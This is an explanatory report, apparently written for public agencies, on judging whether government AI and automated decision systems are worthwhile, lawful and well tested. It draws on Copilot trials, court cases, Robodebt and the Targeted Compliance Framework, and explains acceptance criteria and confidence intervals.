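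The result depends just as much on whose costs the agency counts. A finance office that looks only at the agency's budget sees a gain of $0.30m and approves the purchase. Including the claimants' losses from suspensions would remove almost all of that gain. If each of the 2,800 extra people also spent $40 worth of time finding documents and answering questions, the overall result would be a loss of about $0.09m.

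An economist might also object that recovering overpayments only moves money from claimants to the government, without making the country richer. On that view, the model costs $1.03m a year and produces no financial benefit. The agency can reply that paying people the right amount is valuable in itself, but it then has to say how much it would spend to achieve that.

### What staff say they save

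All of this is a forecast. Once a tool is in use, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without it. Many of the published government attempts to do this concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams.

The simplest method is to ask users. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a trial with 20,000 British officials in 12 organisations from September to December 2024. Towards the end, staff chose a range for the average time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators took the midpoint of each range, counted the highest range as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year.

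Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Just 2% of them had not used it at all, while usage records showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not answer saved no time, the average saving for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That is surely too low, but the survey cannot show by how much. Respondents also had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

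The government's publicity left out these doubts. Its press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, mentioned the result alongside a plan to save £45 billion. In a statement to Parliament, *AI in Government* (2025), a minister called the methodology "robust". The evaluators had warned that readers should consider other research on what such time savings are worth.

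Other trials reported larger time savings. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 British departments and agencies tried AI coding assistants, and Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, reported that they each saved 56 minutes a day. The official announcement, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, gave the saving as 28 days a year. In June 2026 NHS England began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a 30,000-person trial reported savings of 43 minutes per person per day, according to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. Across 505,000 staff, an error of ten minutes in the daily figure would amount to about 84,000 hours a day.

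The Department for Business and Trade (2025), in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, handled self-reports more carefully. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. The 300 usable diaries covered 1,424 tasks. Staff recorded how long each task took, estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot, and noted whether they had used the output and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if staff had discarded the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

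This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours. The adjustment may undervalue new tasks, because an analysis that nobody previously had time for can be useful.

The evaluators also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do short set tasks. An analyst scored the outputs out of five without knowing which came from Copilot users.

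| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and differences in skill could explain much of the gap. Still, the slides show that a time saving means little without a measure of quality. The Excel result also contradicts the diaries, in which staff reported that Copilot sped up data analysis.

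### Records, comparison groups and random assignment

A before-and-after comparison can use records instead of people's estimates. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, studied two units of Brazil's Federal District government whose staff had been trained to use generative AI. According to official records, average processing time fell by 18.2% in one unit and by 50% in the other. Easier cases or a new manager could also have sped up the work, and figures from a similar unit without the training would have helped to rule out such causes. Gomes also designed the training method, so the study is not an independent assessment of it.

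The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) used a comparison group in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. It surveyed 1,716 of its 3,549 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences, sampled to resemble the users in grade and business area. The evaluators then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other recorded factors constant, and concluded that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

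The unadjusted estimate was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, gender, age, type of job and health hardly changed it, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The evaluators suggest that keen users may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving in a simple comparison. This is plausible, but the department had no measurements from before the trial, and it asked people about their earlier interest in Copilot only after they had started using it. The evaluators acknowledge that using the tool may have influenced the answers. Because the estimate depends so much on this one doubtful variable, it needs confirmation from another source.

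It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. The department gives separate estimates for eight tasks, from 9 minutes for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. These average about 19 minutes and add up to 155, so the headline number seems to be the average saving per task, not per day. Yet a total saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to believe, since only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour. The 19 minutes is not directly comparable with the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey.

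Australia's main trial also lacked random selection. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) covers more than 5,765 licences, which agencies gave to staff they had nominated between January and June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency says the participants varied in grade, type of work and experience with generative AI. This variety makes the trial more useful for learning who takes up the tool, one of its aims. But it does not show what the same people would have achieved without Copilot, and managers may well have nominated those most likely to benefit.

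In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so enthusiasts should be about equally common among those with and without it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, explains that researchers can then treat the difference in results between the two groups as the tool's effect. The review distinguishes laboratory experiments, which isolate causes well, from field experiments, which are closer to ordinary work.

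The Central Bank of Ireland ran a randomised trial of generative AI with 143 staff, about 7% of its workforce. Staff did one task that involved understanding documents and another that involved analysing data. The bank registered its plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. According to *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), generative AI can significantly improve performance and productivity, but not in all conditions. Because the trial used set tasks, it cannot show how often staff would use the tool in a normal week.

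Larger field studies outside government suggest this matters. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial with over 6,000 users at 60 organisations, in which people with Copilot completed documents 12% faster. In a related study of more than 7,000 office workers, the average participant used the assistant in only 41% of the weeks.

Random assignment works less well when free chatbots are easy to find. If people in the group without licences use them, the trial partly compares one AI tool with another and will probably understate the benefit of having one. In a 2025 survey of 1,265 British civil servants by the think tank Re:State, 30% said they used AI at work, and 59% of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided (Hill, 2026, *Why we need a Scaling State*).

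The benefits agency could avoid this problem by randomising claims instead of staff. The model would choose which claims to review in one half, and staff would choose as they do now in the other. The agency could then count the money recovered and the wrongful suspensions in each half. For an office assistant, a lottery could decide which teams receive licences first. Large rollouts usually happen in stages anyway, so this would add little cost. A survey may be enough for a cheap tool that the agency can easily cancel.

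### Why minutes saved may not become better services

An accurate measure of time saved does not show that the public benefits. The Government Digital Service could not determine how officials in its trial had spent the time saved. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who answered a question about this said they had put that time into other work, and about 60% said they had improved the quality of their work or planned ahead. These may be good uses, but the department did not measure what the extra work produced. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. However, the department collected little data on productivity because it was not a main aim of the evaluation.

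*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of those who used AI, 79% said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them at work. Managers may not have noticed the gains, or the gains may have been too small to plan around. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and do not represent the whole public workforce.

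Small time savings are hard for managers to use. Twenty-six minutes saved across a dozen emails and meetings does not free anyone to handle another case. Saving staff time also does not shorten the queue if the delay is somewhere else. If a disability claim takes 30 days and the agency spends 25 of them waiting for a medical report, writing the decision letter ten minutes faster will not noticeably shorten the claimant's wait.

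A tool can also create work. Staff have to check its output, and one user at the Department for Work and Pensions felt it would have been better to do a task manually from the start. If officials use an assistant to write longer briefings, their colleagues need more time to read them, and a survey of those officials won't measure that extra time.

Hill compares AI with the electric motor. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s, because at first they used a motor only to turn the central shaft that a steam engine had turned. Large gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. On this argument, an agency that adds Copilot to an unchanged process should expect modest results at first. The comparison does not prove that large gains will follow, and an agency could use it to excuse any disappointing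 trial. The agency should therefore say which part of the process it will redesign and by when.

How staff currently use AI also limits its effect on services. In a survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it, and direct work with the public was the least common use. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, so its results provide little evidence about the people who deal with claimants.

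Some AI uses have benefits other than faster services. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other users, and a user with a hearing disability could relax more in meetings because Copilot made it easy to recover missed details. An agency may reasonably pay for such benefits, but it should then name accessibility as the purpose and offer licences first to the staff who need them, instead of using the average minutes saved to justify a licence for everyone.

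Evaluations also tend to arrive late. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) tested Redbox, an assistant it had built, from December 2024 to March 2025. The evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended and two months after a new department had replaced DBT. Agencies that must decide on licences every year need measures they can take from their ordinary records, such as days from claim to decision and the share of decisions that staff later have to correct.

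## Checking that a use is lawful

An agency that has shown a use of AI is beneficial still has to show that it is lawful. The Digital Transformation Agency warns officials that its impact assessment tool is not legal advice and does not authorise anything, so a team can complete the whole assessment for a use that is illegal.

### Five legal questions

The details differ between countries, but a lawyer reviewing the benefits agency's flagging model would ask roughly these questions, in this order:

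1. Does a law give the agency the power to act, and to act by computer?
2. Does the law require a person to exercise discretion?
3. Does the system rely only on factors that the law makes relevant?
4. Do people get a fair process and reasons?
5. Does the use comply with privacy, discrimination and human rights law?

An agency with the power to recover overpayments may still lack the power to let a computer decide who owes one. The Digital Transformation Agency advises that Australian agencies generally need express authority in legislation before they automate a decision under an Act. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reports in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that social security law contains this authority. The head of the responsible department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law treats those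 decisions as the department head's own, but this does not make an unlawful decision lawful.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why the power matters to ordinary people. The Australian tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to excuse him from interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the office later demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding about the interest.

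Whether a person has to be involved often depends on one word in a statute. If an agency *must* stop a payment when certain facts are true, software can apply the rule once someone has established the facts. If the agency *may* stop the payment, someone has to consider whether stopping it is right in that case. An official who routinely stops every payment has not exercised the discretion, and a court can set the decision aside. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate one without independent external legal advice. Defenders of automation have a point that officials with discretion often treat similar people differently, but it is for parliament to address this by changing "may" to "must".

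A decision-maker also has to consider the factors the statute makes relevant and disregard those it rules out. A machine-learning model, however, uses whatever predicted the outcome in past cases. If people who often move house have more recorded overpayments, the model may give weight to changes of address, which have no bearing on how much benefit the law allows. The agency can defend this while the model only picks files for review, but not if caseworkers start treating a flag as evidence of an overpayment. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of credit scores, holding that calculating one is itself an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it.

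A fair process normally requires the agency to tell people what it thinks went wrong and let them answer before it acts. Its reasons must be specific enough for people to correct a mistake. A claimant told "your employer reported $900 for March and you reported $600" can check the March payslip, but one told only "your claim received a risk score of 0.83" has nothing to check. A right of appeal helps, but the claimant may have gone weeks without money by the time the appeal is heard.

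Privacy law usually restricts how an agency can use personal data it collected for another purpose. Discrimination law covers rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good justification. Suppose a fifth of the people with correct claims were born abroad, and the model wrongly flags 9% of them but only 4% of the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, as in the benefit calculation, so an evaluator who looks only at that rate would miss the difference.

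Human rights law often adds a test of proportionality. A court asks whether the state has a legitimate aim, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. The benefits agency might struggle to show that nothing less intrusive would do, because its own calculation found that extra staff reviews brought a larger gain than the model and inconvenienced fewer people whose claims were correct.

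### How courts have tested proportionality and prior assessments

Dutch authorities used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to link personal data from different public bodies and pick out people to investigate for benefit, tax or employment fraud. The legislation allowed them to use 17 broad categories of data, including debts, housing and education. The state denied that SyRI was a self-learning system, but the judges could not verify this because the state kept the risk model secret.

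On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had argued against disclosing the risk indicators because fraudsters would adapt if they knew them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but said, in effect, that it could not find a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion when nobody outside the government could examine how the system chose people. Authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and without seeing the model the court could not tell whether it linked fraud with low income or a migrant background. The court also criticised the lack of a full independent check before each project on whether linking so much data was necessary.

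The judgment made secrecy about data matching and risk scoring harder to defend, though it did not ban either practice. A safeguard that a court cannot examine does little to help a government prove proportionality.

In Britain, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, a machine-learning technology. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by and software compared them with a watchlist. If there was no match, the system deleted the facial data almost immediately. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the use unlawful on three grounds:

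- the legal framework left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras;
- the force's data protection impact assessment wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8, so it failed to deal properly with the risks to that right;
- the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

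Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and held that the number of other people affected in the same way did not give it more weight. A critic could object that this makes mass systems hard to challenge, since each person's share of the intrusion is always small. The Dutch court, which was judging legislation rather than one man's experience, gave more weight to the scale of the data processing.

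The finding on bias is the most useful one for agencies. The force had seen no clear evidence that the software was biased, and the manufacturer would not reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The court held that the force still had a duty to investigate possible bias itself. Having a police officer check each match before anyone approached a member of the public did not satisfy that duty either. An agency can therefore break the law by failing to check for bias even if its system is unbiased, so its contracts with suppliers need to make the check possible.

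### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a rule-based scheme called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare. The debts it raised had no lawful basis. Centrelink, the federal welfare payment service, compared the income people had reported to it with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for work done several years earlier. When people did not answer or could not produce payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights in question and calculated a debt from the result.

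The law based each fortnight's payment on the person's income in that fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer only if a person's income hardly changes, and many people on benefits move in and out of casual work. Suppose, with invented rates, that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income.

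- annual income: 13 × $1,600 = $20,800
- averaged income: $20,800 ÷ 26 = $800 a fortnight
- benefit on the averaged income: $600 − 0.5 × ($800 − $150) = $275 a fortnight
- supposed debt: 13 × ($600 − $275) = $4,225

She owes nothing, but the scheme left her to prove it, even though the law required the government to have evidence of a debt before demanding repayment.

Officials had warnings from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. A briefing to the minister in early 2015 raised the need for a change in the law, but the later cabinet proposal indicated that none was needed. From 2017, members of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government kept the scheme running and did not appeal, although an appeal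 might have produced a binding ruling. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the department draft advice that cast similar doubt on the debts, but officials never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, concluded that the practice was unlawful.

Later that month the Federal Court declared in *Amato v Commonwealth* that a demand based on averaged income was not valid. The government had conceded the case, so the judge made the declaration by consent. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement that included $112 million in compensation. He said the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further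 $475 million.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The commission said that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. But having staff do the calculation would not have fixed the legal fault, because an officer who averaged the woman's income by hand would also have arrived at $4,225. Automation let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times with few staff placed to notice it.

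### A one-word change in the Targeted Compliance Framework

When the commission reported, another Australian welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was already cancelling payments unlawfully. The government introduced it in 2018 to penalise unemployed people who miss required tasks, such as job searches and appointments. Its software is rule-based, not machine learning. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, decides on the heaviest penalties. People who repeatedly miss tasks enter a "penalty zone". After a third failure there, they lose the payment, wait four weeks and have to apply again. At the 2025 rate for an unemployed person with a partner, four weeks of payments came to about $1,430.

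Until April 2022, the law required the government to reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected someone's excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was the appropriate response. For example, the official might decide not to cancel the payment of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

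Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a payment as soon as a Services Australia officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. An officer had looked at each case, but nobody had considered the question that parliament had added. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agencies unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers in this way before DEWR stopped the practice in July 2024. Information Age put the number at 1,009, apparently by adding 45 later cancellations under another provision. The Ombudsman's finding is a formal opinion, not a court ruling, but DEWR accepted all the recommendations.

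DEWR said the amendment was meant to match existing practice, so no process had to change. The memorandum accompanying the bill partly supports this, but it also states that officials could decline to impose a penalty that was "not the appropriate response", and the enacted wording did not narrow that discretion. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake in April 2021, when it asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". DEWR answered that it intended no change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

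The later checks failed because they made the same assumption. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, the written instructions for what the system should do. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported officers' decisions, but assumed that it supported the automatic cancellations. These checks could find departures from the rules but not show that the rules were out of date.

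Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR may not have needed to stop at once, but concluded that it should have acted when it received the draft advice. By waiting, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

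### Tracing each rule back to the law

DEWR also commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to compare the software with policy and the business rules. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) concluded that nobody could show how the business rules followed from legislation or policy, or how the code followed from either. The department had no complete register of the system's design, and years of quick fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code. Deloitte found no sign that the software had ever included a way to exercise discretion. It would not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions, though it also said it was not giving legal advice.

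DEWR had described three incidents, which affected at least 1,326 people, as IT defects. Deloitte found that in two of them the software had worked as designed, but its designers had translated policy into rules incorrectly. Deloitte wrote that this finding raised its confidence in the system's technical stability and lowered its confidence in the decisions. Staff had introduced the fault behind the third incident while repairing an earlier one. Deloitte later corrected references and a case summary in its full report, but stated that the findings were unaffected.

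A traceability table supplies the missing links. It lists each condition in the statute with the system rule that applies it, a test of that rule and the person responsible. The benefits agency could start with these two rows, based on an invented statute:

| Condition in the statute | System rule | Test and expected result | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 12: income does not include the housing supplement | Subtract the supplement before calculating income, both for new claims and for the past cases used in training | Enter wages of $300 a week and a supplement of $80; income should be $300 | Head of benefits policy |
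| Section 30: an officer may suspend payment after considering hardship | A flag opens a review; payment continues unless an officer records a decision to suspend and the reasons on hardship | Flag a claim, confirm an overpayment and choose not to suspend; payment should continue | Head of claims decisions |

Suppose the income limit is $350 a week. If the software wrongly counts the supplement, the test claimant's income is $380 and the claim looks overpaid. Under the correct rule, the income is $300 and there is no overpayment. Whoever writes the test must take the expected result from the statute, because the specification missed the exemption.

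Removing the supplement from a machine-learning model's inputs may not be enough, because the model can still reproduce the errors in mislabelled past cases through a related input, such as rent. The policy owner should therefore have someone recalculate a sample of the past cases that staff labelled "overpaid".

The agency also has to read the table from right to left, tracing every system rule that affects a claimant back to a legal condition. If a rule has no legal condition behind it, the agency should ask why the rule exists. Deloitte complained that DEWR's documents mixed rules that came from the program with rules that only kept the computer system working, which made them harder to compare with the legislation.

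Each row should record which version of the law the owner checked. When parliament amends a section, the owner should reopen every row that cites it, rewrite the expected results and test the existing software against them. The owner should do the same after a relevant court ruling or a change to the software. In 2022, a DEWR tester could have entered a case in which the officer rejects the excuse but decides against cancellation. The software had no place to record that decision, so the tester would have found the problem before the new law took effect.

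The table cannot resolve a dispute over what a section of the law means, and a row based on a misreading will pass its test for years. But the table records the misreading and the name of the row's owner, so an outside lawyer can find the mistake.

### Why a legal opinion is not enough

A lawyer who approves a design is assessing a description of the system. Even if the lawyer's opinion is correct, the running system may be unlawful because the description left something out, programmers built something else or the law changed afterwards. Staff can also use a lawfully designed system unlawfully. If officers in the benefits agency approve every suggested suspension without reading the file, the system passes the test in the second row of the table even though nobody exercises the discretion.

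For example, on 24 September 2024 DEWR paused the penalty of cancelling payments to people who had not got back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. The legal position was clear and the department had made the right decision, but the system still cancelled the payments of another 45 people. DEWR told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes had caused this and that it had added daily manual checks.

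An agency therefore has to examine real decisions as well as the design. Suppose a lawyer checks a random sample of 300 suspensions against the statute and finds none unlawful. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate of unlawful suspensions is below about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If it suspends 2,000 people a year, up to about 20 of those suspensions could still be unlawful.

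Decisions outside the software matter too. Private employment services providers set most job seekers' tasks and report missed ones, so corrected software would not have protected someone whose provider had wrongly reported a missed appointment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), found that DEWR's oversight of these companies was ineffective and that its efforts to put things right for people whose payments it had cancelled were unfair. According to Shepparton News, many people had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back.

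DEWR also commissioned lawyers to review whether its decision-making followed the law. The page where DEWR reports its progress describes the review's scope but not its findings, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the repairs address everything the lawyers found.

In August 2025 DEWR promised in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that it would not resume reductions and cancellations until it could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law. A year later its secretary, Simon Duggan, set out a new plan in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Subject to testing, the department would first resume cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing suitable work. Both resumed on 26 October 2026. The penalties for persistent failures, including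 the cancellations behind the 964 cases, remain paused until early 2027 while the department adds human involvement where the law requires discretion.

Several welfare groups objected in a joint statement that the department had not adequately shown how its processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions (Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*). The department says it is testing, mapping and documenting every process that might affect a payment. This is the right work, but its journey maps and fact sheets for job seekers explain how a penalty should operate and do not prove that the software operates that way.

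The figure of 964 covers only one type of cancellation, so the number of people affected may be much larger. The Antipoverty Centre counts more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year under the rules that have now returned, though not all of these were necessarily unlawful. The department began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that more than 50,000 would receive an invitation, but their cancellations were not necessarily unlawful either.

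Legal safeguards for automated decisions have been slow to take effect. The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, bias, privacy and other matters. DEWR delayed this after the Royal Commission, to stay consistent with the Attorney-General's Department's work on automated decisions across government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman rejected this reason because DEWR could have made the rules and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after parliament imposed the duty, and has not yet finalised it.

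A more general duty begins on 10 December 2026, under 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act. Federal agencies and other organisations subject to the Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The benefits agency could comply by stating that a program uses income records to flag claims, without revealing whether the program counts the housing supplement.

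## Testing a system before it is used on the public

A system that looks lawful and beneficial on paper can still fail on real cases. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test high-impact uses, but each agency decides how good a result has to be. An agency without access to the model itself can still test the system by sending it cases and studying the answers.

### From purpose to pass mark

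An agency approves a system for an intended purpose: a documented task with stated users, setting and limits. Testers have to turn that purpose into acceptance criteria, the measurable thresholds that a system must meet before anyone may use it. The Digital Transformation Agency advises officials to choose criteria that show when a possible harm is under control, and to make them specific, objective and verifiable. For its flagging model, the benefits agency might adopt these:

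| Possible harm | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments go unnoticed | Sensitivity | At least 80% |
| Staff question people whose claims are correct | Specificity | At least 95% |
| People born abroad face more wrong flags | Difference between their false positive rate and other claimants' | At most 1 percentage point |
| The software misapplies the statute | Tests in the traceability table | All passed |
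| A missing income record distorts the score | Share of such claims that go to staff without a score | 100% |

The first two thresholds come from the benefit calculation, in which the model barely paid for itself at those rates. Officials should fix the thresholds before they see any results. Otherwise, if they spend a year on a system and learn that it finds 76% of overpayments, they will be tempted to decide that 75% is enough.

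After the test, the agency launches the system, fixes it or stops. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests a test report that gives the result of each test case, the root causes of failures, and which fixes the agency must make before launch.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a fuller sequence for the Cross-Government Testing Community, a group of testers from British departments and agencies. The framework covers rule-based software as well as machine learning, generative models and agents. Teams evaluate the model separately from the whole system, which includes screens, data flows and connections to other software. They set performance targets during planning, then check the data, the trained model, the complete system and its readiness for live operation. The tests are grouped into nine modules: data, functionality, fairness,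 explainability, robustness, speed, integration, user acceptance with ethical review, and monitoring. Teams decide how thoroughly to carry out each module based on the risk. Testers then recommend that the agency proceed, proceed with conditions or rework the system.

The check on readiness for live use can reveal faults that an accuracy score does not show. Staff should be able to override the system, reverse its decisions and shut it down, and testers should measure how long a shutdown takes. If the benefits agency could turn off its model only by stopping all payments, it would have to fix that before launch, no matter how accurate the model was.

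The framework is optional for British departments, and its figures, such as a 90% accuracy target, are only examples. A team could therefore complete all nine modules with thresholds its system was certain to meet.

### Choosing the test cases

Test results indicate how a system will perform in use only if the test cases resemble real ones. Testers usually draw a random sample from all the cases the system will handle. Past investigations are easier to collect, but staff opened them because something looked suspicious, so they contain too many overpayments and few of the ordinary claims that a model might wrongly flag.

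Random sampling is expensive when the cases of interest are rare. Only 2% of claims are overpaid, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. To find 200, staff would have to review about 10,000 claims, which would cost $1m at $100 each. The agency can save money by grouping claims by the model's score, checking a larger fraction of the high-scoring ones and weighting each result by the number of claims it represents. It must still check plenty of low-scoring claims, because those include the overpayments the model missed.

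Testers also have to keep test data out of training. A model can score well on cases it has already seen by memorising them. In Boban's example, a model is 99% accurate on its training data but only 85% accurate on separate validation data, which is a warning that it has memorised too much. If the test cases have leaked into training, both scores are high and testers miss this warning.

Leakage can happen in several ways:

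- The same person's claims from two different years end up in both sets. The agency can prevent this by splitting the data by claimant.
- An input contains information from after the event. If staff send more letters once they suspect an overpayment, a model that uses the number of letters will seem to predict overpayments while only repeating what staff had already found.
- Developers adjust the model after each test and run the same test again until it passes. A repaired system therefore needs fresh cases.

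A random sample may miss rare but foreseeable problems, so testers add robustness tests with difficult or altered inputs. One method is to make a change that should not affect the output, such as listing a claimant's payslips in a different order, and check that the score stays the same. Boban also recommends testing the boundaries of rules. If people qualify with an income below £20,000, someone should enter exactly £20,000. Other tests use missing fields, heavy traffic or a deliberate attempt to fool the system. Testers should report these results separately from the accuracy on the random sample, because they chose these cases for their difficulty.

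### How much a test result proves

A system that gives 190 correct answers out of 200 is right 95% of the time in the test, but its true accuracy on all cases may be somewhat higher or lower. A confidence interval gives a plausible range. The Wilson interval works well for proportions, even in small tests:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 190 correct answers out of 200, the interval runs from about 91% to 97%. If 20 of the cases concern people with a disability and the system gets 19 right, the score is still 95%, but the interval widens to about 76% to 99%. The agency cannot conclude from those 20 cases that the system works equally well for this group.

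Many testers use a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), whose normal approximation is misleading in small tests. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it gives an upper limit of about 105%. If every answer is correct, the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, as if the test had proved the system perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian alternative.

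How closely a test can estimate sensitivity depends on the number of overpaid claims in it, not the total number of claims. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with a sensitivity of 88% on 30 positive cases, for which the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%. Suppose the benefits agency's model finds 160 of 200 overpaid claims, exactly the required 80%. The interval is then 74% to 85%. If everything else in the benefit calculation stays the same, the agency's yearly result could be anywhere from a loss of about $150,000 to a gain of about $160,000.

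An acceptance criterion should state whether the score itself or the lower limit of its confidence interval has to reach the threshold. Requiring the lower limit to reach it is stricter. In a test with about 250 overpaid claims, the model would have to find 85% of them for the lower limit to reach 80%.

When a test finds no serious errors at all, the agency can work out how high the error rate could be without making that result surprising. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

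r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 error-free cases, r is about 1%, as in the lawyer's sample of suspensions.

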